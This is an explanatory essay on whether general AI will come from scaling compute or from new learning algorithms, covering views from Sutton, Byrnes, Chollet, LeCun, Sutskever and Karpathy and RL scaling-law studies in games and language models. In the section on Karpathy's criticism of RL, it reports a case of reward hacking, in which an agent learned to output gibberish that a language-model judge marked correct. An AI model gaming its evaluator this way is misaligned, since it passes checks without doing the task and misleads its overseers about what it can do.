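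GPT-4 used about twice the forecaster's estimate of the brain's total compute in 2023, and Astra is estimated to have used nearly a hundred times that total. The brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or so, which makes GPT-4 a weak test and Astra a better one. The forecaster expected that general AI might also need some new algorithms, but thought compute was unlikely to hold back projects that exceeded the brain's total by several orders of magnitude. If systems of Astra's size or a little larger still fall well short of people on unfamiliar tasks, that would be a reason, under the forecaster's model, to look for a better architecture or learning algorithm.

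### One large run or a thousand smaller ones

The scaling view predicts that good architectures perform similarly when they are large. Suppose a company can afford one training run of Grok 4's size. It could instead give each of a thousand architectures a thousandth of the compute, but by Branwen's formula, that would raise the loss by about 39%. To match the single large run, the best candidate would have to be a thousand times as efficient as the company's usual design, and none will be if the scaling view's prediction is right.

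A search with small models is much easier to justify. If the company uses 10% of its compute for small trials and the rest for the final run, the trials make up for the compute they use once they find a design that is about 11% more efficient. Later runs can use the better design too. Most of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024 went to work other than final runs, which is consistent with this approach. The scaling view is therefore a strong argument against training many architectures at full size, but a weak one against testing many at small scale.

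All of this depends on one architecture's advantage staying about the same as models grow. If loss falls faster with scale for one architecture than for another, the gap will widen with every larger run, and choosing the wrong design early will become a bigger mistake.

### Learning from people or from experience

Many people cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to scale up language models. When Patel raised this, Sutton agreed that language models use massive computation, but objected that they also depend on huge amounts of human knowledge. He said they learn what a person would say, while an agent needs to learn what will happen if it acts. In ordinary conversation they have no goal that makes one reply right and another wrong, and an unexpected response from the user doesn't change their parameters. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language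 models, which would make them another example of the bitter lesson.

Patel replied that language models could be the starting point for learning from experience. RL needs at least an occasional success to reward. If an agent gets sixteen attempts at fixing a bug and has a one-in-a-million chance each time, it will almost certainly fail every time and learn nothing. If training on human text has raised that chance to one in four, the agent has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Patel also pointed out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a system can work out the consequences by computation, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. He conceded that starting from human knowledge needn't be harmful, but said in practice researchers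 always get locked into it.

David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing agents, and Sutton describe the alternative in more detail. They want agents to learn continuously over months or years instead of in short conversations, and to interact directly with the world through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment. They think rewards should come from measured results. A fitness assistant, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, while the user's feedback adjusts how much each measure counts. They also want agents to be free to develop ways of reasoning that don't imitate human thought.

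Silver and Sutton's leading example supports Patel's position. AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving theorems, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton also write that the shift to experience may already have begun in language models, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's use of RL to teach a model to reason. Sutton has since named the coding agent Claude Code among systems capable of true discovery because they can test their results, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether human text is a good place to start, and whether an agent must keep learning while people use it.

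Learning from the physical world could also move the bottleneck away from compute. Silver and Sutton note that a drug trial cannot finish overnight, however good the agent that designed it. More chips would let an agent think harder about each result, but it would still have to wait for the next one.

Some prominent supporters of scaling have changed their emphasis. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the early believers Branwen names, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). OpenAI still scaled up for Astra, which it released ten months after the interview.

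Sutton is now working on a new architecture called OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, which he presented in a talk in China in July 2026 (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*). An OaK agent would set its own subproblems, learn a skill for solving each one, and use those skills to plan in large steps. Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, and puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He said in the talk that nobody can build OaK yet and that AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

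## The case that design and learning speed matter more

Others share Sutton's view that AI needs a new kind of learner more than larger training runs, and they point to how quickly people learn. A teenager can learn to drive with about ten hours of practice, while AI systems usually need far more experience to reach the same skill. If developers found a design that learned as fast as a person, the compute they already have might be more than enough.

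### One human lifetime of computation

Steven Byrnes puts numbers on this idea in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). The lifetime anchor is the estimate in Cotra's forecast of the computation one human brain does from birth to adulthood. It starts from a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, whose middle estimate is that simulating a brain takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute and would cost roughly $1 million at Grok 4's estimated cost per FLOP.

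Byrnes assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that people could understand this algorithm and will eventually discover it. He says he doesn't fully believe these assumptions. If they hold, he thinks it plausible (meaning a chance of more than 25%) that after the discovery, developers would need less than ten years to build industrial-scale systems, and less than $10 million to train one. In that case, the hardware for general AI would already exist.

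Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight. She expected an artificial learner to be less efficient than a brain, partly because human inventions typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their counterparts in nature, so she multiplied the 10²⁴ FLOP by about a thousand. She then ruled out the scenarios with the least compute, which raised the estimate further.

Byrnes replies that this counts the inefficiency twice. On his figures, a chip-based simulation of a brain would draw about 200 kilowatts, while a real brain runs on about 20 watts, so the estimate already includes a 10,000-fold inefficiency. He expects the right multiplier to be well below 1, because engineers who understood the algorithm wouldn't need to simulate neurons. For example, thirty neurons wired in a loop can produce a steady rhythm that a programmer could get from a sine function in one line of code.

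Cotra's other main objection was that companies could already have paid for such a run, yet none had produced a transformative system that way. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP in 2019, and enough compute for many versions of the lifetime estimate would have cost a few tens of millions of dollars, or at most a billion. Byrnes answers that companies couldn't have done the run because nobody has discovered the algorithm it needs.

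His answer is sound, but it would let him dismiss almost any evidence against the claim. Astra's training used nearly a thousand lifetimes' worth of compute on Carlsmith's figure, and Byrnes could say that Astra, too, ran the wrong algorithm. The large runs since 2020 do show that a lifetime's compute isn't enough with the methods developers have tried at that scale. A brain-like algorithm also seems hard to find, since so many well-funded researchers haven't found one, though most of them were working on ordinary neural networks.

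If Byrnes is right about how much compute training takes, a search would also take much less. A thousand candidates, each trained for one lifetime, would together take about as much compute as Astra. But someone would first have to describe a set of candidates that included the right algorithm. Byrnes expects that after many smaller experiments, one or two full-length runs will be enough, as he believes happened with GPT-3.

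### Intelligence as learning efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, makes a different argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He says that skill at a task doesn't measure intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence instead as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. In simplified form:

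intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. Chollet defines all the quantities except skill in terms of information, and nobody can calculate them exactly for a real system.

Suppose two agents both learn to handle 90% of a hotel's bookings correctly, one after practising on 20 bookings and the other after two million. If neither knew anything useful beforehand, the first scores 100,000 times higher on Chollet's measure. Another two million bookings might raise the second agent's skill to 95%, but its score would fall by almost half.

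So extra training data can't make a system more intelligent, in this sense, just by making it more skilled. The hotel may not care, since it only wants the bookings handled. An agent could also need so much practice that Chollet would consider it very inefficient, yet still do well on tasks outside its training and so count as general. Efficiency matters more when nobody can provide that much practice, as with a new disease or a robot that breaks something each time it fails.

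The result also depends on when the counting starts, because the agent produced by Clune's slow outer loop looks inefficient if the count includes that loop and very intelligent if it doesn't.

Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC to make comparisons with people fairer. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles require only basic ideas that people acquire very early, such as objects and counting. Even so, a score on ARC doesn't measure how much a system practised on similar puzzles beforehand.

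### Learning on the job

Other critics think larger models will still lack specific abilities, such as continual learning, which means learning while in use. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write that AI models learn essentially nothing once people start using them. When conditions change, engineers have to collect new data, choose a training method and produce a new version. The three researchers don't think a larger training set can solve this, because real life keeps changing and always includes cases missing from the data.

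They propose a system with three parts. System A learns by observing, as a language model does when it predicts the next word. System B learns by acting, as in RL. System M decides when to use each, much as a toddler might watch another child play with a new toy before trying it. Observation can make trial and error easier. In one experiment they cite, an agent learned to condense the images in Atari games into a few useful features, and then did as well with RL as an agent that received hand-coded descriptions of each game.

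But their plan for building this learner might itself take a lot of compute. They want to use two nested loops inspired by evolution, one of which adjusts System M and the starting states of the other two parts. This is similar to Clune's method, in which the outer loop uses the most compute.

### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). It is building world models, which predict what will happen next, including the results of an agent's own actions. An agent with a good world model could compare the predicted results of several actions before trying one.

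In a speech in February 2026, LeCun said that agents can't exist without such predictions and that language models can't make them. He also said that all public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through the eyes in four years, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He concluded that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence. In Seoul that October, he said that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most real-world information is much harder to predict, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

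By LeCun's count, a four-year-old has received as many bytes as all the text on the internet, which doesn't fit well with the idea that children learn from very little. Much of this data is repetitive, though, because one moment of vision is usually very similar to the next. His argument is therefore more about the kind of data a system learns from than about the amount.

He has also varied in how firmly he dismisses language models. Hindustan Times reported in February that he considered them a dead end on the way to general AI. In June he said, according to Observer, that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". If they are a slow path rather than a dead end, more compute could partly make up for the wrong design.

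### Planning and reliability

World models would help with hierarchical planning, which means breaking a goal into smaller goals at several levels. Someone who wants to open a café has to find premises, which involves visiting a street, which involves walking through a door, but they can plan the café without considering individual leg movements. An agent with ten possible actions each second has 10⁶⁰ possible plans for a single minute, but only a million if it instead chooses among ten learned skills that take ten seconds each. Sutton's OaK design is meant to learn such skills. Language models can already write a sensible list of steps for opening a café, so the harder part is connecting those steps to detailed actions and changing the plan when something goes wrong.

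Reliability matters more as tasks get longer, because uncorrected mistakes add up. An agent could reduce this problem by noticing and fixing its own mistakes, which is one reason critics connect reliability with learning on the job.

### Sutskever's age of research

When Ilya Sutskever said in November 2025 that AI was returning to an age of research, his main point was about how well models generalize. He told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that they generalize "dramatically worse than people", and described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

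Sutskever compared two students to explain how such a model can also do very well on difficult tests. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first. He also suspects that companies, perhaps without meaning to, choose RL environments that resemble the public tests, which would make scores rise faster than usefulness.

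Sutskever expected a hundred times more compute to make a difference, but not to transform what models can do. He also pointed out that important ideas had needed little compute. AlexNet, the network that brought deep learning to prominence in 2012, was trained on two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. So a small experiment may be enough to find an idea, but persuading everyone that it is worth using may take a much larger one.

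Sutskever has a commercial interest in the claim that a company can do without the most compute, because he runs Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals. He declined to describe his ideas for better generalization, so outsiders can't judge them. He also said that human neurons may do more computing than people think, in which case the lifetime anchor would be too low.

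A few days after the interview appeared, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep improving models but that something important would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). This claim is more cautious than the phrase "age of research" suggests, and it is harder to test because steady improvement would also be consistent with it.

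### Karpathy's complaint about RL

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, objected to RL in Patel's *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview. RL makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including any wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who solved a maths problem would instead look back and work out which steps had helped.

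A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information. If only 3% of attempts succeed, the average is about 0.2 bits per attempt, even if each attempt runs to thousands of words. A model training on text, by contrast, can compare its prediction with the right answer at every word.

Scoring each step separately would give RL more information, but is difficult to automate. Developers often use another language model as the judge, and the agent learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Karpathy recalled a case in which an agent suddenly seemed perfect at maths. Its solutions started normally and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge had not encountered before and marked as correct.

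Sutskever is more hopeful about value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows right away that something went wrong. But he thinks RL can do the same things without a value function, only more slowly. If he is right, developers can make up for the lack of a value function with more compute.

Karpathy expects AI to need perhaps three to five more major changes to its learning algorithms, and also much better data and hardware. When he rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for recognising handwritten digits, adding 33 years of improvements in methods halved its errors, but reducing them further took ten times as much data and much longer training. He said his estimate that general AI was about a decade away was mostly intuition.

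### What evolution supplied

A zebra can run within minutes of being born, which Karpathy takes as evidence that evolution builds a lot into the brain. Comparisons between people and AI often leave out evolution's contribution and count only what a person has experienced since birth. Karpathy calls pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, a "crappy evolution". If he is right, it is fairer to compare a child's learning with what a model learns after pretraining than with pretraining itself.

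Patel replied that evolution must have supplied mostly a way of learning, because DNA is too small to hold much detailed knowledge. Human DNA has about three billion letters, or less than a gigabyte, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Karpathy largely accepted this, but said that pretraining also produces a way of learning, along with a lot of memorised facts. He would like to remove most of the facts and keep what he calls the cognitive core, which he thinks might need only a billion parameters.

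Driving is weak evidence that people learn better than current AI, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve vision and movement. Sutskever remembers that he could already recognise cars well at five. He thinks mathematics and programming are better examples. They are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically, so human skill at learning them suggests that people have a better general learning method. But an adult who learns to program has already had years of language and schooling, so the comparison with a model is still imperfect.

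Byrnes agrees that evolution supplied the learning algorithm, so none of this counts against him. His argument would be weaker if evolution also supplied many detailed settings that the algorithm needs, because people might be unable to discover those settings by studying a few principles.

### Learning within a prompt

A model can still learn from its prompt after training, although critics are right that its parameters stop learning. Patel compared how much information a model keeps from its training and from its prompt. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model, on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The version with 70 billion parameters can store only about 0.07 bits per token in those parameters. When it reads a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, or 35 million times as much. This difference helps explain why models handle a chapter in the prompt much better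 than one from their training data, though it measures storage rather than understanding.

A new conversation starts without any of this. Karpathy thinks people transfer some of the day's experience into long-term memory while they sleep, and that language models have nothing equivalent. A scaffold can save notes for the model to reread, which works well for facts, such as a client's preference for email. It is less promising for skills, just as a person can't learn the violin only by reading notes about practice.

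Patel suggested that models might learn to manage their own memory if RL rewarded them for doing well over many sessions, but Karpathy wasn't convinced. If this approach did work, continual learning would come from giving existing designs more training, and compute would again be an important limit.

### What benchmark gains could refute

Several things that once seemed out of reach have become possible. At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It succeeded too rarely to learn from rewards, but developers now train such agents starting from a language model. Language models have also nearly solved Chollet's first set of ARC puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% on them. These results are a good reason to be cautious about claims that language models will never be able to do something.

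LeCun's claim that large language models can't predict the consequences of actions would be hard to maintain if agents built on them kept succeeding at long tasks unlike any the developers had trained for, especially tasks with robots. If the tasks resembled the training, Sutskever's comparison with the over-practised student would explain the results just as well.

Higher scores wouldn't answer Chollet's objection unless testers also measured how much practice and prior knowledge the scores required. They wouldn't answer Karpathy's either, since a company can get better results from a wasteful method by using more compute. If every test task begins with a fresh conversation, the scores also wouldn't show whether models can learn on the job. And they couldn't refute Byrnes, because the success of an algorithm that uses a lot of compute doesn't show that no other algorithm could succeed with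 less.

They could show, though, that developers don't need the cheaper one to build a general agent.

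## Does RL in games and simulated worlds improve predictably with compute?

A company deciding whether to train an agent with more compute would like to know in advance how much the agent will improve. For language models, a formula fitted to small training runs can predict the loss of a much larger one. RL is harder to predict because an agent's behaviour determines what it experiences. If an agent never leaves the first room of a game, more training won't teach it anything about the second. Games are convenient for studying this because a computer can run thousands of copies at once and score every attempt.

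### OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which an AI player makes around 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play it using PPO, a common RL algorithm that limits how far each update can change an agent's behaviour. The agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. In April 2019, after ten months of training and about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, it beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Training GPT-3 a year later took about five times as much compute.

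The team also made the problem easier. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters, simple scripts bought its items, and a hand-written reward function gave it points for things like collecting resources as well as for winning.

During the ten months, the team changed the network, the training program or the game rules more than twenty times, and adapted the partly trained agent each time. They then trained a new agent from scratch with the final setup. This took about a fifth of the compute, and the new agent won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Starting with the final setup would therefore have saved most of the compute, but the team needed the long run to find it.

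Extra hardware sped up training less than proportionally. In smaller tests of early training, an agent that learned from eight times as much data per update reached a given skill level only about 2.5 times sooner, so it used roughly three times the compute.

### Board games and Elo

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures how skill depends on compute by training about 200 small agents, since one long training run can't show this. The agents played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones trained them with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns from games against itself and looks ahead through possible moves.

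He measured skill with Elo, the rating system used in chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives the first player's chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

Equal players each have a 50% chance, and a player with a 200-point lead has a 76% chance.

Once agents were better than random, ten times the compute added about 500 points until they approached perfect play. A 500-point lead gives about a 95% chance of winning. In Jones's summary, an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. He notes that the odds would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. An agent with ten times the training compute also needed only about a fifteenth as much compute for looking ahead during the game to play equally well.

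The slope was the same on every board, so Jones could use results from small boards to predict results on large ones. But adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If that continued, an 11 × 11 board would take about 49 times as much compute as a 9 × 9 one. Progress can therefore be predictable and still require more compute than is practical. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found similar patterns in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

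### When the score rises unevenly

In a game without an opponent, the obvious measure of skill is the average score, but it can jump even when the agent isn't learning any faster. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of Starpilot, a game in which a spaceship flies sideways and shoots at enemies. The player gets one point for each enemy and ten for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but little more to average 15 or 20.

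Hilton and colleagues therefore replaced the score with what they call intrinsic performance. This is the least compute with which any network in a family of similar networks, whatever its size, can reach the same average score. If the cheapest way to average 10 points takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, then every agent that averages 10 points has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵, even if its own training took more. They found that intrinsic performance, I, roughly follows this law:

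I^(−β) = (N꜀/N)^(α₁) + (E꜀/E)^(α₂)

N is the number of parameters and E is the number of steps the agent takes in the environment. The other symbols are constants fitted to each game. If the network is too small, the first term on the right dominates and more practice hardly helps. The second term dominates when the agent has had too little practice, and then a larger network hardly helps. For example, they calculated that in Starpilot even an infinitely wide network would need about half the steps their largest network took to reach the same final score.

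The law fitted three simple video games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and a handwritten-digit labelling task, but its constants varied widely. To use compute efficiently, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits. Hilton and colleagues suspect this is because a Dota 2 player may wait a long time to find out whether an action was good. When they simulated such a delay in the digit task by making it harder to tell which answers had earned the rewards, the training needed rose roughly linearly with the length of the delay.

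Intrinsic performance can't predict the score of a training run larger than any yet tried, because it only converts known scores into the compute needed to reach them.

### The DeepMind study

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Google DeepMind researchers Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the best training settings, the best network size and the resulting skill from small runs, then checked their predictions with larger runs.

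They trained their agents with A2C, a fairly simple RL algorithm. The network has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each possible action, and the critic is a value function that estimates how much reward is still to come. Suppose the critic estimates 5 more points but the agent gets 8. The training program then makes the actions that led to those points more likely, because the result was 3 points better than estimated. If the agent had got 4, the program would have made those actions less likely.

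The researchers chose two very different games, Starpilot and Craftax. Starpilot has fast and slow enemies, gun turrets and clouds that block the player's view, according to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Craftax is a survival game described in *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024). The player gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and fights through nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies. There are 65 achievements, each worth 1 to 8 points. The effects of the potions change from one game to the next, so the player has to discover them each time. One of the game's creators, who knew its rules well, needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run for the first time.

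Both games generate new levels automatically, so an agent can't do well by memorising one map. Zheng and colleagues set aside 1,024 levels of each game for testing.

They first tuned the batch size, which is the amount of experience used for each update, and the learning rate, which controls how much an update changes the parameters. At each of several compute budgets up to 10¹⁷ FLOP, they tried seven batch sizes and seven learning rates on four sizes of network, or 196 combinations, and repeated the runs because luck has a large effect in RL. The best batch size grew in a regular way with compute, while the best learning rate changed much less. They then used results from budgets up to 10¹⁶ FLOP to predict the best settings at 10¹⁷. The predicted settings gave an average score of 32.0 in Starpilot, compared with 32.3 for the best combination they tried, and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with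 64.8.

To find the best network size, they trained networks of different widths with equal compute. A wider network does more calculation for each frame, which is one step of the game, so it trains on fewer frames. With each tenfold increase in compute, the best network used about 2.7 times as much calculation per frame and trained on about 3.7 times as many frames. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the predicted best size was 3% off in Craftax. It was 31% too large in Starpilot, but this hardly affected performance.

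### What ten times the compute bought

Zheng and colleagues measured skill with Elo ratings, although both games are single-player. They had every agent play the same test levels and compared agents in pairs. The agent with the higher score on a level won, and a tie counted as half a win for each. They calculated the ratings from these results, with the rating of a randomly acting agent set to zero. A one-point win earns the same credit as a twenty-point win, so sudden jumps in the score matter much less.

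The ratings fitted a simple law:

Elo = a + d × log₁₀(C)

C is training compute in FLOP, and a and d are constants for each game. The slope d is the number of Elo points gained from ten times the compute, which was about 224 in Craftax and 241 in Starpilot. By the Elo formula, an agent with ten times the compute should win about 78% of comparisons in Craftax and 80% in Starpilot. Twice the compute should win about 60% in either game. To win 99%, an agent would need about 3,700 times the compute in Craftax and 2,000 times in Starpilot.

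The researchers fitted the law to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and tested it on larger ones:

| | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted Elo at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| Actual Elo at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Predicted Elo at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| Actual Elo at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,312 | 2,186 |

A similar law for the average score extrapolated worse in Starpilot and didn't even fit the small runs well in Craftax.

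The Craftax agent trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP reached 54.0% of the maximum reward. The previous best published result was 20.6%, from Gautier Hamon's 2024 agent, *transformerXL_PPO_JAX*. As recently as November 2025, *Multi-Agent Craftax* described the game as unsolved. But the new agent trained on 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for Hamon's. At five steps a second, that is more than 850 years of continuous play compared with about 25.

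Hamon's agent used a transformer to remember earlier events, while the DeepMind agent used an LSTM, a memory component from 1997. The DeepMind agent did much better despite its older design, after 34 times as much practice, which fits the view that scaling improves agents. But Zheng and colleagues didn't train Hamon's design on 135 billion frames, and it might have done better still.

In both games, the largest run also scored about 80 Elo points below the law's prediction. The law predicts that score for a run with less than half the compute. In Craftax, going from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP added only about 98 points instead of the predicted 224. If the slope stayed that low, an agent trained with ten times the compute of another would win only about 64% of comparisons between them.

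There may be less worrying explanations. The Craftax result at 10¹⁸ FLOP was unusually good, which makes the next gain look small. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the researchers tried only the settings and network size they had predicted, so they may have missed better ones. But the Starpilot agents scored below the prediction at both sizes, by 41 points and then by 80, which is consistent with a gradual slowdown. A few runs at 10²⁰ FLOP would help settle this and would still take far less compute than OpenAI Five did.

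### When the smaller network won

Larger networks normally make better use of larger compute budgets. In Craftax, however, the larger of two networks did better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, the smaller did better at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger did better again at 10¹⁵.

Zheng and colleagues think the game's rules caused this. On most floors, the player has to defeat at least eight enemies to open the way down. On the first floor the way is already open, so fighting earns points but isn't necessary. The entrance to the dungeon below is in the middle of a mountain and harder to reach, so the agents learned to fight first. When they later learned to reach the dungeon, which is worth more points, they stopped fighting. Since they no longer used both skills, they didn't need a larger network to hold them. The smaller network then had the advantage because it could practise on more frames with the same compute.

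The agents' achievements are consistent with this explanation. At 10¹⁴ FLOP the agents rarely entered the dungeon, and at 3 × 10¹⁴ they entered it but avoided fights. The researchers still call their explanation a conjecture.

They compare it to ray interference, a problem that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) named in *Ray Interference*. It occurs both when skills compete for the same parameters, so that improving one makes another worse, and when the agent's own behaviour generates the experience it learns from. An agent that gets worse at a skill then also gets fewer chances to learn it.

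Schaul and colleagues show this with a task simple enough that they can calculate how learning proceeds. The agent sees one of two signals and has to choose the action that matches it. Let p be its chance of choosing correctly for one of the signals. With RL, the average update for that signal is proportional to p × (1 − p). If a teacher shows the agent the right answer, the update is proportional to 1 − p. At p = 0.01, the RL update is a hundred times smaller than the teacher's. So if learning the first signal pushes p for the second down to 0.01, the agent's progress almost stops once it has mastered the first. With eight signals and eight actions, the agent hit several such plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before.

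The plateaus disappeared when each signal had its own network, or when the agent chose its actions at random while gathering experience. Neither solution suits a general agent very well, because separate networks can't share what they learn, and an agent that acts at random would rarely survive long enough in Craftax to see the lower floors. If skills in real tasks interfere as badly as in this toy problem, a better algorithm could help more than a great deal of extra compute. The problem was much milder in Craftax, where about three times the compute put the larger network ahead again.

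A search that dropped designs after small tests could have chosen the wrong network here, because the one that did better at 10¹⁵ FLOP did worse at 3 × 10¹⁴.

Because of the reversal, the researchers left out the 10¹⁴ FLOP runs when fitting the laws for Craftax's training settings. Hilton and colleagues also got a good fit only after leaving out the earliest part of training. These exclusions are reasonable for predicting large runs, but nobody would know beforehand when the irregular early period would end in a new and harder game.

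### A separate law for each game

Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law covers all RL environments, because progress depends on how a game's rules and rewards interact with the way the agent learns. Average reward can also hide how well an agent learns the hardest skills. In Craftax-Classic, a simpler version of Craftax with 22 achievements, Matthews and colleagues found that a PPO agent could average 90% of the maximum reward after a billion steps. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a PPO agent that trained for 100 billion steps. Its gains began to diminish at around 10 billion steps, when it was finding a diamond in only 35% of games, and even the fully trained agent struggled with the two most complex achievements.

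Poor settings, rather than a shortage of compute or a bad design, can also cause a plateau. In Kinetix, another demanding environment, an earlier PPO agent stopped improving after about five billion steps. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO* reports that agents kept improving long after that point when they trained in many more parallel copies of the environment and the researchers adjusted the other settings to match.

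All the agents in the DeepMind study used A2C, so it doesn't show how other algorithms scale. The researchers used only one network design for each game and varied only its width. They fitted a separate law for each of the two games and didn't test whether either would hold in a third. They tested each agent on new levels of the game it had trained on, so the results don't show how the agents would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

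To find out how another design scales, someone would have to repeat most of the experiments, which used much more compute than one final run. The search for settings took about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in each game if the researchers ran every combination five times, as they did at the largest budget. Comparing network sizes in Craftax took another 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Together, that is about 25 times the compute of a single run of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

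Even so, doing all this for a thousand designs would take about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than GPT-3's training and about a two-thousandth of Grok 4's. Small networks use chips inefficiently, so the runs would take more GPU-hours than this suggests, but a large AI company could still afford them. So compute doesn't stop such a company from comparing a thousand agent designs on a game like Craftax. It would be harder to find a game in which the best designs would also make the best general agents.

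## What has scaling RL on language models shown?

The game-playing agents in the DeepMind study began by acting at random. A language model begins RL after pretraining, so it can already solve some problems some of the time.

### How RL works on a language model

The model answers the same problem several times, and a checker scores the answers. In mathematics, the checker usually compares the final result with a known answer. In programming, it runs the model's code against tests.

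Many developers use versions of a method called GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and gets 4 right, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The average reward is −0.5, so a right answer is 1.5 above average and a wrong one is 0.5 below. The update makes every word of the right answers more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing.

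The most useful problems are therefore those the model solves only sometimes. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on the company's first in-house reasoning model, describes a way to find them. The model first makes 16 attempts at each problem. If 5% to 80% succeed, it continues to 128 attempts. It trains on the problem only if 10% to 80% of all the attempts succeed.

### Growth since DeepSeek-R1-Zero

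In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts its RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts all of V3's own post-training, the work that follows pretraining, at 5,000 GPU-hours, so R1-Zero's RL still used 20 times as much.

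Other companies expanded RL at a similar pace. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for its reasoning model o3 as for its first one, o1, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Cursor, which makes a program for writing code with AI, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) that it had trained its new coding model with 20 times as much RL as the previous version, starting from the same pretrained model. It said that post-training had used more compute than pretraining.

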